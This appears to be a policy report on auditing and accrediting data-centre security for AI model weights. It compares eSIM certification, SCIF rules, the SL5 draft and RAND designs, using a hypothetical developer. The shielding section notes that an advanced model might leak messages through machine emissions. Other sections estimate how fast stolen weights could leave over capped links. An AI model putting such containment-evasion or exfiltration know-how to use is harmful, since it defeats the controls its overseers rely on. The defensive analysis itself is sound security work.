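Keys are small enough to protect with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations internally, so the keys need never leave it in readable form. The Methodology's document list specifies modules certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for such devices, and configured to meet that level. Encrypted profiles can be kept in ordinary storage as long as their keys are secure. Marlow could do the same with the checkpoints at sites A and D by encrypting them and keeping the key in a module.

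Hardware security modules cannot protect weights in use, because they have nowhere near enough memory or speed to run a model. A single copy of the two-terabyte model would fill at least 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a large training run uses thousands of chips. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the chips shield data from the software and administrators around them. An auditor would still have to verify that this was working across a whole hall of machines, instead of checking a few modules in a locked rack.

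A limit on outgoing data protects model weights far better than it protects SIM keys. At RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief could send out 25,000 SIM keys in the first hour. SAS-SM auditors therefore have little reason to measure how much data can leave a site, but this would be one of the most useful things to measure at a site that stores weights.

An operator can also recover from a theft more easily than a developer can. If someone steals a customer's key, the operator can cancel the profile and issue a new one. Marlow could not cancel a stolen copy of its model, so even a brief lapse between audits could do permanent damage.

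The GSMA Standard's list of threats also does not specify how skilled or well funded an attacker might be, which a scheme for weights would need to do. The list divides people into employees and outsiders, with and without authorised access. RAND's levels depend on the attacker's skill and funding, so a site that met every SAS-SM requirement could not claim on that basis to have reached SL3 or any other level.

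### What would carry over to site A

Nobody is known to apply SAS-SM's audit steps to model weights today. If a scheme for weights borrowed these steps, most of them would work at site A with some changes.

| SAS-SM step | How it might work at site A |
|---|---|
| The supplier discloses every sensitive area | Same, plus a search of Marlow's systems for stray copies of the weights |
| Auditors check staff screening and training | Same, for both Marlow's researchers and the colocation company's technicians |
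| Auditors tour the site and check badges, cameras and guards | Almost unchanged |
| Auditors check the hardware modules | Same for the keys to stored checkpoints, but no help with weights in use |
| Auditors trace an input file through the logs | They trace a checkpoint from the training run to storage, and on to sites B and D |
| Dry audit with test data | Marlow uses a dummy model made of random numbers |
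| Wet audit after four to six weeks of live work | Auditors visit during a real training run |

The dry audit would adapt particularly well, because a dummy model of the right size would move through Marlow's systems much as a real one does, and it would not matter if someone stole it. The wet audit is harder to time. Four to six weeks into a long training run, the checkpoints might still be far from the finished model, which would give Marlow time to fix problems before the weights reached their full value. But an auditor who visited then would not see how Marlow handled the final and most valuable checkpoint.

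Auditors might also find it harder to judge what they saw. GSMA publishes technical specifications for eSIM services, so an auditor can check a system against them. Marlow's training software has no public specification, and researchers may change it every day. The auditors would probably have to concentrate instead on what the software is allowed to reach, such as storage and outside networks.

Some of the tests would be new. In one, the auditors would try to send the dummy model out of site A through each outgoing connection, including in small or compressed pieces, to see whether the limits worked and whether anyone noticed. Another would establish who could read the memory of the AI chips, whether through the management plane, through debugging tools or by removing a machine from its rack. The auditors could examine just a sample of machines if they had evidence that Marlow configured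 them all identically.

The third would be a penetration test, which RAND's SL2 benchmark includes but SAS-SM audits do not. At higher levels, matching the attacker in a test would be impractical. A SAS-SM visit takes two auditors four and a half days, while RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 people for a year. A certificate for SL4 would therefore have to rest largely on expert judgement of the site's design, supported by narrower tests of its most important defences.

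## Can the rules for government secure rooms be used for model weights?

A developer could build a room for model weights that meets the physical rules for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), but the US government would not accredit the room just because it held weights. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the 2010 directive on SCIFs, applies only to intelligence agencies and to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which even people with a security clearance need separate approval to see. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published the draft SL5 standard, which adapts the physical rules to weights and has the company do its own accreditation. No site is publicly known to meet the draft standard.

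Some weights may already be in SCIFs because the ODNI directive requires an agency that uses a model to process SCI to keep the machines in one. The room also protects the weights, but the agency accredited it to protect the intelligence material.

### How a room becomes a SCIF

Many SCIFs belong to private companies. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, puts the number of secure areas of all kinds in the US private sector at over ten thousand. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, says most look like ordinary offices except for their unusual locks, heavy doors and lack of phones.

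A company that wants a SCIF needs a government sponsor, because only an intelligence agency can accredit one. The agency must have SCI work for the company to do. If a contractor with a SCIF wants to bid for another agency's work there, the ODNI accreditation standard requires a sponsor for that work and the approval of both agencies.

The project team writes a Construction Security Plan. *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a set of slides from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME), lists the plan's contents, including the site security manager, the accrediting authority, the location and the expected dates. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, which covers physical and technical security, the accrediting official must make sure that the team weighs threats, vulnerabilities and costs during planning, design and construction. Starting at the planning stage is sensible because shielding is much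 cheaper to add to a drawing than to a finished wall. SAME also advises designers to put the requirements into the drawings instead of telling builders to "build to ICD 705".

When the room is ready, the accrediting official or a deputy inspects it and reviews the paperwork: a detailed checklist of the facility, operating procedures, emergency plans, the construction plan and any requests for waivers. A specialist reviews the protection against stray radio and electrical signals that can leak information from equipment, a field the government calls TEMPEST. SAME (2024) lists this specialist among the government's own staff on a project. The accrediting official can also order a search for hidden listening devices.

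The official then issues the letter of accreditation, which states whether the room is for open or closed storage. In open storage, staff can leave material out in the room, while in closed storage they lock it in government-approved containers when nobody is there. Any computer network is approved after the room is. The agency must have the room re-evaluated at least every five years.

When a room cannot meet every rule, the accrediting official asks for a waiver in writing, explaining the mission need and exactly how the room would depart from the standard. The decision belongs to the agency head or one named senior official, who cannot be the accrediting official. The agency must report each waiver within 30 days to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), the part of ODNI that sets the detailed rules.

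Every intelligence agency must accept a SCIF that another has accredited without a waiver. An agency that moves into another's SCIF accepts the host's accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs. A SCIF can also store another organisation's material for up to seven days without the usual sharing agreement. Accepting one another's accreditations saves agencies from inspecting the same room repeatedly, but it only works because they all use the same standard and trust one another's officials.

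### Time, cost and a pending revision

Building a SCIF is slow. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article by a property consultancy, estimates that planning, construction and accreditation usually take 12 to 24 months or longer. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, for rooms that range from the size of a shipping container to a whole building. For a hall of 50,000 square feet:

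50,000 × $350 = $17.5 million

50,000 × $1,000 = $50 million

These prices are for offices, workshops and similar spaces, so they are only a rough guide to a hall full of AI chips, which needs far more power and cooling. The chips would probably cost several times as much as the room.

The rules are also about to change. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to Fisher. Holland & Knight (2025) reported that contractors had until the end of 2025 to produce plans for complying, but the NCSC withdrew the requirement for plans on 4 May 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Version 1.5.1 of ODNI's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets the current construction rules and remains in force until a revised version appears. A site for weights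 built to the current rules may therefore open after they have changed.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a project of a US think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the institute, says participants include decision-makers at AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers, as well as government representatives. The draft's acknowledgements name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though Thiergart and colleagues note that a contributor does not necessarily endorse the whole document. The group wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so version 0.1 concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Thiergart and colleagues' web edition, marked as updated on 4 June 2026, still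 appears to be version 0.1. Its page on buildings, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, has the same rules on zones, alarms and accreditation.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. They argue that more of such models' value would come from use inside the company than from customers. The draft therefore calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. Marlow could train and use a model on this network at site A, but it could not connect site B, because site B answers requests over the internet.

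**Red and Black Zones.** A Red Zone is a secure area for all systems with a network path to the weights or other protected secrets, and for the places where staff access those systems. A Black Zone has no such path, and can be in the same building. At site A, the training hall and its control room would be Red, while a reception desk with ordinary internet access would be Black. Network connections determine the boundary, so a forgotten cable between the hall and the reception desk would mean the desk no longer qualified as Black.

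Inside the Red Zones, the systems that handle the weights directly form a smaller, separate network called a Weight Enclave. Training, running and fine-tuning the model all happen there, as does research on its inner workings. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in it, and researchers cannot write and test code there interactively. These restrictions may be among the hardest for Marlow to accept, because its researchers change their code often. Researchers, or the model, can run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the secure network. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building.

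The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must enclose it completely. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and must be shielded and unable to open. Every opening for power, air and fire suppression has to preserve the barrier. This is harder in a data centre than in an office, because AI chips need thick power cables and large pipes or ducts for cooling. The draft also keeps the SCIF rules on soundproofing, which were written to stop conversations being overheard and would matter more in a control room than in a hall of noisy machines.

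**Shielding.** Red Zones need shielding against radio signals and equipment that stops an outsider from learning anything from the power line. All devices must be wired, with no wireless equipment, cameras or microphones for video calls. Racks in a Weight Enclave that process protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies:

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10,000,000,000

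With 100 decibels of attenuation, an outside receiver would get one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The extra layer is partly a precaution against the model itself, since an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying a machine's emissions. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

**Entry and staff.** Everyone enters a Red Zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops one person from following another in. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so an attacker using insiders would have to recruit two of them or get one to deceive the other. Visitors, including suppliers' repair technicians, need a constant escort by someone at the top level of the draft's vetting scheme, and the company logs what the visitors do.

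The company vets its own staff. They complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and those in the most sensitive posts also have interviews and repeat screening every 13 months. A private company cannot consult most of the records that a government investigator can. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limit and say developers may need government help. The two-person rule also depends on vetting, because it is weaker if an intelligence service could place both people.

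**Alarms.** Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes for open storage and within 15 minutes for closed storage, as in a SCIF. The draft does not specify whether a hall of machines counts as open or closed storage, but Marlow could not lock running AI chips in a safe, so the 5-minute limit seems to fit site A best. Encrypted checkpoints on drives in an approved safe might qualify for the 15-minute limit. Either limit is useful only if the doors and walls delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive.

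The draft also calls for AI chips that protect the weights even from their host computer and that resist physical tampering, so a compliant room would not be enough. As of March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and commercial designs were not intended to stop physical attacks. Marlow could therefore finish the building at site A and still have to wait for suitable chips.

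### Should the company accredit itself?

The draft's biggest change from ICD 705 is that the company's chief security officer or the site security manager is the accreditation authority.

| | SCIF under ICD 705 | Site under the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the room protects | SCI | Weights of models that the company designates, and related secrets |
| Who accredits it | An official of an intelligence agency | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
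| Who vets the staff | The US government | The company |
| Who can grant a waiver | The agency head or a named senior official, never the accrediting official | Nobody named |
| Who keeps a central record | NCSC | Nobody named |
| Who must accept the result | Other intelligence agencies, if there are no waivers | Nobody |

The practical case for letting a company's own security chief accredit its rooms begins with the lack of an alternative, since ICD 705 gives no official the job of accrediting a commercial room that holds no SCI. Developers could lose years of building time if they waited for Congress or an agency to create that job. The security chief also knows where the weights are, can inspect the site on any day, and understands software that an outside official might take months to learn. Outside assessors may be scarce too. In July 2026 the US Defense Department suspended third-party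 cybersecurity assessments of its contractors, partly because there were too few assessors, according to the law firm McDermott.

A chief security officer who acts as accreditor has a conflict of interest, because he or she works for the company that wants to pass. If Marlow has a billion-dollar training run waiting, its executives will not want to hear that a wall needs rebuilding, and they can replace the person who tells them. The officer may also be judging defences that he or she designed. The site security manager is an even odder choice for accreditor. A SCIF's construction plan lists this person separately from the accrediting authority, whereas the draft would allow one person to do both jobs.

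In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and what the answer implies for a site's real security.

Government accreditation is not fully independent either, since the accrediting official may work for the agency that wants to use the room. Much of the assurance comes from others. A different official decides on waivers, the NCSC keeps an inventory of SCIFs and can assess them, and other agencies may have to trust the room with their own material. The draft provides a replacement for the accrediting official but not for these checks.

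The company would also have a lot of freedom over what it was certifying. It would set the capability threshold above which a model needs protection, the limit on outgoing data, and how often that limit is tested. It would choose which parts of ICD 705 apply, depending on whether it was worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research. Two companies could make very different choices and both truthfully claim to have certified a site under the draft, so a customer or regulator would learn little from the claim unless the company published its choices.

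Marlow could fix part of this without any new law. Its chief security officer could certify site A, and a board committee could decide whether to grant waivers. Each waiver would be in writing and set a deadline for correcting the problem. An outside accreditor, public or private, would add more assurance because Marlow's executives could not overrule it. Until there is one, "internal approval" would be a more accurate term for the result than "accreditation".

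### How much does a slow link help?

The draft's limit on outgoing data is unusual because it could protect the weights even if an attacker had already taken control of machines inside the enclave. Hardware at the boundary caps the rate at which anything can leave. Thiergart and colleagues leave the rate open, to be set according to the size of the model and the attacker. Purely as an illustration, suppose Marlow caps the link at 1 megabit per second. Sending its 2-terabyte model would take:

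2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 16,000,000,000,000 bits

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds

16,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 185 days

At 1 megabit per second and about four bytes per token, the same link could carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text every second. The limit works because a model's answers are usually tiny compared with its weights, and the draft calls for other controls where this isn't true. Marlow could stay under the limit by sending out only final answers, without the much longer reasoning that the model writes first.

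The 185 days assume that the thief needs the whole file. A compressed copy would leave sooner.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| The model at four bits per weight | 0.5 terabytes | 46 days |
| A tenth of the full size, the largest effective size RAND advises defenders to assume | 0.2 terabytes | 19 days |

Nineteen days is uncomfortably short if nobody is watching the link. But these times assume that the thief can use the link's full capacity. If the thief could take only a tenth of it without anyone noticing, each time would be ten times longer. Marlow could also choose a much lower cap, such as the 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND suggests. That is 1,125 times slower than 1 megabit per second, but it would leave room for only about 28 tokens a second, too few for a busy research team.

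The cap has to apply to everything that leaves the enclave, because ten links at 1 megabit per second would cut the transfer time from 185 days to less than 19. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. The draft requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media, which makes the drives and the people who carry them a more attractive target than the link. An accreditor would need to measure the link, count the drives and check who held the keys.

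### RAND's design for running a finished model

The draft is meant to make SL5 compatible with ordinary research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead proposes a site that would only run trained models (inference) and is intended to protect them at SL5. To achieve this, RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not claim that they would suit most users.

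The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and controls the flow of data with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. One common kind has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. RAND also relies on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a design has a particular property, such as never allowing data from one part to reach another.

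*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes similar choices in a project to protect an AI data centre from state attackers. Comer works at RAND, but it is unclear from the slides whether the two designs are the same. Comer and Young listed the steps the site had to perform and removed every feature those steps did not need. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs and very few staff on site, and they accepted that the service might be slow or intermittent. They see limited benefit in starting with a general-purpose data centre and adding controls, which is closer to the approach in the SL5 draft.

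RAND says its sites could be built now with proven technology, whereas Thiergart and colleagues are waiting for better chips. The narrower purpose of RAND's sites may explain some of the difference, because fixed software and few connections give an attacker fewer ways in. But RAND is still recommending detailed design and prototypes, so its claim has not yet been tested on a working site.

For an accreditor, a site like this would remove some of the most difficult work. There would be no daily software changes to follow and little network access to review. Several things would still need checking:

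- **The proof.** A formal proof applies to a design and depends on assumptions. Someone independent would have to check that the property it proves is the one that matters, and that the assumptions hold in the real building.
- **The hardware.** The accreditor would need evidence that the finished circuits match the proven design and that no supplier altered them. A hidden radio transmitter would not appear in the proof.
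- **The installation.** Every diode has to face the right way, and there must be no other connection around it.
- **The software.** A cryptographic fingerprint can show that the approved version is the one running, if the accreditor trusts the device that reports it.
- **The way out.** Questions have to get in and answers have to get out. A diode on the outgoing path would stop an attacker from sending commands back through it, but it would happily carry the weights out if they could reach it. The accreditor would have to confirm that they cannot, or that the path is too slow to matter.
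- **People and deliveries.** Technicians will sometimes replace failed parts, so the accreditor would need to see how the site controls what they bring in and take away.

Marlow could not convert site A into a site of this kind because it trains models there and constantly changes its software. It would need a fifth site, and customers using that site would have to accept a model that Marlow could rarely update.

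## Who is covered when the developer rents the building or the cloud?

When a developer rents space from a colocation company or cloud provider, the host's certificate covers only the host's own work. An auditor who approves the host's locks, guards and generators does not check whether the client leaves its weights on an unprotected server. The client still benefits, because its own auditor may accept the host's certificate instead of inspecting the same facilities again. The main schemes divide responsibility between host and client differently, and some things can fall outside both certificates.

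### How SAS-SM separates the host from the client

GSMA's eSIM scheme has the most detailed public rules on this, although nobody is known to apply them to model weights. Under GSMA's *SAS for Subscription Management (SAS-SM) Scope Definitions* (2024), a host certified for Data Centre Operations and Management agrees with each client on how to divide responsibilities, but its certificate never covers the client's application or data.

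GSMA also distinguishes local from cloud hosting by whether the client has physical access to the machines. Marlow's site A would count as local hosting, even though the colocation company owns the building, because Marlow's staff can walk up to the racks. Site B would count as cloud hosting because Marlow can reach the machines only over a network.

GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Monty UK Global Ltd London 0227* (2026) describes a real arrangement like site A. Monty holds the certificate for its own unit in a data centre belonging to Digital Realty, a large colocation company. The certificate covers Monty's profile preparation and its data centre operations. Digital Realty appears only in the address, and the list of supporting sites is empty. Another tenant in the same building could not rely on this certificate.

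Cloud providers can be certified in two ways, according to GSMA's *Cloud Deployment of Subscription Management Solutions* (2023). A provider can obtain its own certificate, which any number of clients can then use, or a client can include the provider as a subcontractor in its own audit. In the second case, the auditors examine only the services that this client buys and reach a single verdict on both companies, and the client is responsible for any failure by the provider. A large provider would probably prefer its own certificate, since it could otherwise face a separate audit for every client.

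When the provider has its own certificate, the two audits divide the requirements roughly as follows.

| Requirements | Host's audit | Client's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, organisation and staff | For the hosting service | For the client's own operations |
| Physical security | Data centres, and places from which the host's staff manage them | The client's own premises, such as a room where it keeps keys |
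| Keys | Only if the host rents out hardware security modules as a service | Yes |
| Handling of sensitive data | No | Yes |
| Computers and networks | The cloud services and the infrastructure beneath them | The client's application and how the client configures it |
| Separation of customers | Yes | The client must keep its customers' data in certified locations |

The row on sensitive data matters most for weights. If a scheme for weights copied this division, the cloud provider's auditors at B would leave it to Marlow's auditors to check how many copies of the model existed and who could read them. Nobody would check either if Marlow had no audit.

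### Why auditors certify a whole cloud region

A cloud region can contain many data centres, and the provider may move a client's work between them without telling the client. GSMA therefore certifies the region as a unit. Its auditors can visit only a sample of the data centres if the provider manages many of the controls centrally and applies them very consistently. The rules set no minimum sample, so the auditors decide how many to visit. They consider, among other things, whether the provider runs each building itself or rents it from a landlord, and whether the landlord has other tenants there.

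GSMA gives the example of a provider with ten data centres in each of three regions. The auditors visit three in Paris and find them consistent, so they visit only two in Berlin. In New York, the provider runs six of the buildings and a landlord runs the other four, so the auditors visit two from each group. They find serious inconsistencies in one group. After the provider fixes the problems, the auditors return to both of that group's buildings and add another building to the sample. Each region's certificate lists all ten data centres, including those the auditors did not visit.

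Sampling is good at finding faults in a design that the provider repeats everywhere, but bad at finding a fault in one building. Suppose one of the ten Paris data centres had a broken door lock and the auditors chose their three visits at random:

3 ÷ 10 = 30% chance of visiting the building with the broken lock

The auditors would miss it 70% of the time. This matters more for weights than for most data because a thief needs only one copy. The machines that run a frontier model may also be in only a few of a region's buildings, with different power and cooling from the rest. An auditor checking site B should ask which buildings these are and visit them instead of sampling from the whole region.

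### When a client's certificate rests on the host's

GSMA's certificate for Valid's site near Madrid runs until June 2028. It lists two AWS regions, Ohio and Paris, as supporting sites for cloud hosting, but gives "See AWS certificate" in place of their end date. AWS reported in a blog post that these two regions and four others were certified through October 2026. For Valid's certificate to last its full term, AWS would have to keep both regions certified for 20 months beyond that.

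Under GSMA's rules, the client's certification lapses if the host's does, so the client depends on these renewals. The chain can also include more than two companies. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Amazon Web Services multi region 1025* (2024), an earlier certificate for Ohio and Paris, depended in turn on the continued certification of a supporting site.

The client's auditors check that the host's certificate includes the particular cloud services the client uses. They also check the client's own work in each new region, even if the region is already certified. At a minimum, GSMA expects them to review:

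- how the client has configured and patched its new servers
- its firewall rules
- any keys it has created or imported
- its logging and monitoring
- its risk assessment and continuity plans for the region
- whether its internal audits cover the region.

AWS says several software companies have "inherited the controls" of its certification, and that doing so can save a startup many months. The saving is plausible, since the startup does not have to build and certify a data centre. But the startup inherits only the controls that AWS operates, so it would still be responsible for a badly written firewall rule.

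A client can also use different kinds of hosting for different activities. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate GieseckeDevrient Mobile Security America Inc. Atlanta USA 0327* (2025) covers profile preparation only on local machines, but it covers the discovery service on local machines or in two regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud. A certificate for Marlow would similarly need to cover training under local hosting at A and customers' requests under cloud hosting at B.

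### What Azure's certificate covers

GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Microsoft multi region 0625* (2024), which was valid until June 2025, covers 13 Azure regions in the US, Europe and Japan. It lists more than 140 data centres by code, such as AMS04 in the West Europe region. Its scope is Data Centre Operations and Management, plus a service that rents out hardware security modules. According to its notes, clients have no physical access to the machines.

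The certificate also lists Azure OpenAI Service and Azure Machine Learning among the Azure services in scope, but this doesn't show that GSMA's auditors approved the way Microsoft stores OpenAI's models. The certificate does not mention weights, and the auditors worked from requirements for hosting eSIM services. They examined only a sample of services, so they may not have looked at Azure OpenAI Service. Even if they did, a host's audit would not have covered the requirements for handling sensitive data.

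In early 2025, a developer running a model in Microsoft's West Europe region could truthfully have said that the region had SAS-SM certification. The certification would have been reasonable evidence about Microsoft's guards, doors and infrastructure, but not about who could copy the model or how fast they could transfer it out of the data centre.

Customers should check the certificate instead of the provider's summary. Microsoft's *GSMA*, an undated web page about the accreditation, lists ten regions but omits Germany West Central, Sweden Central and West US 2, which are on the certificate. A page could also list a region that the certificate no longer covers.

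### How other schemes divide responsibility

**SOC 2.** A company's SOC 2 report can treat a subcontractor in two ways. In an inclusive report, the auditor tests the subcontractor's relevant controls as well as the company's own. This requires the subcontractor's cooperation, which a large cloud provider has little reason to give to one customer. In a carve-out report, the company names the service it buys and lists the controls it expects the subcontractor to operate, but the auditor does not test them. If Marlow obtained a carve-out report for its service at B, Marlow's customer would also need the cloud provider's report. If the provider had carved out a landlord, the customer would need the landlord's report to learn how access through the doors is controlled.

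SOC 2 reports also list controls that the client must operate for the host's controls to work. For example, the colocation company at A might require Marlow to tell it when an employee leaves. If Marlow forgets, the former employee's badge still opens the outer door, but the colocation company may receive a clean report because it followed its own procedures.

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation sets the boundary of its certification in a scope statement, and has to consider where its work depends on other organisations. Schellman's 2024 certificate for Microsoft covers the management system supporting Azure and other online services, including their development, operations and infrastructure. It does not cover what customers do with those services. Marlow could obtain a certificate for training models at site A. Its auditor would check how Marlow chose and monitored the colocation company,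 but might never test the colocation company's doors. Marlow could also limit the scope to its office and leave out site A, so a customer has to read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

The US government's FedRAMP and defence cloud programmes let a client's system inherit controls from a provider that is already authorised. The authorisation documents assign each control to the provider, the client or both. The provider alone would normally be responsible for securing Site B's doors. Logging might be shared, with the provider recording activity on its infrastructure and Marlow recording what its own software did. The official who authorises Marlow's system then reviews the combined controls.

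This is a better way to find gaps than comparing two SOC 2 reports, because both companies work from the same list of controls and must account for every control between them. But inheritance applies only to the system under authorisation. If Marlow sold a government version of its model through B, the authorisation would not cover the training hall at A, which holds the same weights.

### Sites A and B, item by item

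Suppose each host holds a certificate for its hosting service, and Marlow holds one for its own operations at both sites. The table shows how the SAS-SM division could apply to weights, as a model for a scheme that does not yet exist. Firmware is low-level software built into hardware, and a hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine between several customers.

| Item | Who controls it at A | Who controls it at B | Whose certificate covers it | What neither certificate may cover |
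|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Colocation company for the building, Marlow for its hall | Cloud provider or its landlord | Each company's, for the doors it runs | Spaces above ceilings and below floors, if each company assumes the other checks them |
| Guards | Colocation company | Cloud provider or its landlord | The host's | A landlord's guards, if the host's audit left the landlord out |
| Racks | Marlow | Cloud provider | Marlow's at A, the provider's at B | Usually nothing |
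| Power | Colocation company | Cloud provider or its landlord | The host's | The electricity grid outside the site |
| Firmware | Marlow | Cloud provider | Marlow's at A, the provider's at B, for installing updates | How the manufacturer writes and protects the firmware |
| Hypervisor | Marlow, if it uses one | Cloud provider | Marlow's at A, the provider's at B | Usually nothing |
| Encryption keys | Marlow | Marlow, perhaps using the provider's hardware module | Marlow's, and the provider's for the module | Weights in the chips' memory after decryption |
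| Staff vetting | Each company, for its own staff | Each company, for its own staff | Each company's | Technicians from manufacturers and subcontractors |
| Incident notice | Colocation company | Cloud provider | The host's, for having a process | Whether the notice arrives soon enough for Marlow to act |

Firmware is the clearest gap. Marlow can install the manufacturer's updates promptly, and its auditor can check that it does, but neither can easily tell whether someone tampered with an update before the manufacturer released it. Altered firmware can also survive an administrator wiping the machine and reinstalling its software. The SAS-SM guidance has no separate heading for firmware. A scheme for weights would need one, and would probably have to rely on evidence from the manufacturers.

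The gap in audit coverage for keys is largest at B. Marlow's auditors can check who is allowed to use a key, and the provider's auditors can check the module that stores it. Once the machines have decrypted the weights, protection depends on the provider's hardware and on software that both companies run. An auditor would have to examine how the hardware and software work together, and neither company's audit does this by itself.

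*GSMA Inquiry*, by the security research company Security Explorations, reproduces a September 2024 reply in which GSMA explains that a certified site's incident process must include notifying any outside parties that a security incident at the site may have affected. The host would still have to recognise that Marlow was one of those parties. A fast link could also carry the model out in under half an hour, so notice three days later would help an investigation but would not stop the theft.

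Marlow could fill some of these gaps through its contracts. GSMA requires a certified company's contracts with subcontractors to include a right to audit them or an equivalent arrangement. The contracts must also let the company require subcontractors to take part in the scheme's audits. Marlow could ask its hosts for the same rights, along with notice within an hour and vetting of visiting technicians. The colocation company might agree because a whole hall is a large sale, but a cloud provider with thousands of customers is more likely to offer its standard terms.

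### Other tenants and the landlord's contractors

At A, Marlow shares the reception, corridors, loading bay and cable routes with other tenants. An attacker could rent one rack and get a legitimate badge for the outer doors. The building's front door would not stop that attacker, so it would not count as one of the two barriers that RAND's SL3 benchmark requires. Marlow would need two barriers of its own, and an auditor should test the route from a neighbour's rack as well as from the street.

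At B, another customer may run software on the same physical machine, or share its storage and network. GSMA makes the host responsible for keeping customers' data separate, giving each customer's processes their own identity and limiting the use of shared resources. Marlow cannot check most of this itself. It could rent whole machines to avoid sharing them with other customers at the same time, but it would probably still share the provider's network and management plane. The provider would also have to verify each machine's firmware before handing the machine over, because an earlier customer with full control of it might have altered the firmware.

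Contractors are harder to exclude because electricians, cooling engineers and cleaners need regular access. Some work in rooms that tenants never see. SAS-SM auditors assess a data centre's guards whether the host employs them or brings them in from another firm, and a scheme for weights should treat maintenance staff the same way. If the cloud provider at B rents its building, an electrician may work for a maintenance firm that the landlord hired. Marlow has no contract with either of them, so it depends on the cloud provider to pass its requirements down.

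Marlow would have no neighbours in a single-tenant building, but contractors would still need access. Marlow could set one rule for everyone who enters, and an auditor could ask why each person on the access list needs to be there. Such a building costs more, and having one well-known tenant makes it easier to identify as a target. A new building would also have no record of past audits. These disadvantages are probably worth accepting for finished weights in use, because the machines hold the model in readable form. A locked room in a shared building would usually be enough for encrypted checkpoints whose key is elsewhere.

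## How are backup stores, operations centres and other supporting sites treated?

Under GSMA's eSIM scheme, auditors examine a supporting site for the work it does, but the certificate belongs to the primary site. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can cover many similar sites even if auditors have visited only some of them. The SL5 draft, the only one of the three that deals with model weights, is stricter than both and would hold every connected facility to the full standard.

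### Primary and supporting sites

In its current Methodology, GSMA defines a supporting site as one that provides infrastructure or services, within the scope of certification, to a primary site or a cloud region. The supplier nominates its primary site, and the auditors have to agree. A primary site must carry out the live service's key ceremonies, the formal procedures for creating and installing important cryptographic keys. If several sites do this, GSMA prefers the one that meets the most of five further tests, such as being where the security manager works.

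A scheme for weights would need a different test, because keys are not the main thing it protects. The obvious choice is the site that holds readable weights for longest, which for Marlow is probably site A. The office at C would meet more of GSMA's five tests, because Marlow's security manager probably works there, but it should hold no copy of the weights. The choice affects the name and address on the certificate more than it affects security, because every site must meet the requirements for its own activities either way.

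The supplier is usually accountable to GSMA for its supporting sites. The primary site's auditors check that it uses a supporting site's services properly, but don't examine those services in detail again. One audit of a supporting site can therefore count towards several certificates. In GSMA's example, staff at a centre in Chicago manage a provider's regions in Paris, Berlin and New York. The auditors visit Chicago when they certify Paris and rely on that visit for Berlin. They visit Chicago again when they certify New York, because the centre provides additional services to that region. This approach would also suit model weights, since a flaw in a central system could expose every copy, and such a system deserves one thorough examination.

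GSMA's public list of certified sites shows the year each primary site was first certified. GSMA's *First Certified Date on SAS Certified Sites List* explains that supporting sites have no such date because they "do not hold independent SAS certification". The date for a cloud provider is the year it first certified any region, so a newly certified region may appear to have a long record.

### How the rules differ by type

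The 2021 Methodology, which GSMA has since replaced, gives fuller rules for each type of site than the current version does. The table combines the two. (Sites from which administrators log in remotely are a further type, with rules of their own.)

| Type | When auditors examine it | Can it hold its own certificate? | How it appears on the supplier's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre where the supplier has physical access to its machines | During the main audit | Yes, if the host applies for certification of its hosting service | Usually as the address of the primary site |
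| Backup site | With the primary site, straight after it, or separately | Not normally, if it does only backup work | As a supporting site, by name and address |
| Centralised or outsourced IT, such as a network operations centre | With the primary site, straight after it, or separately | Only if it also provides a service that the scheme certifies | As a supporting site, by name and address |

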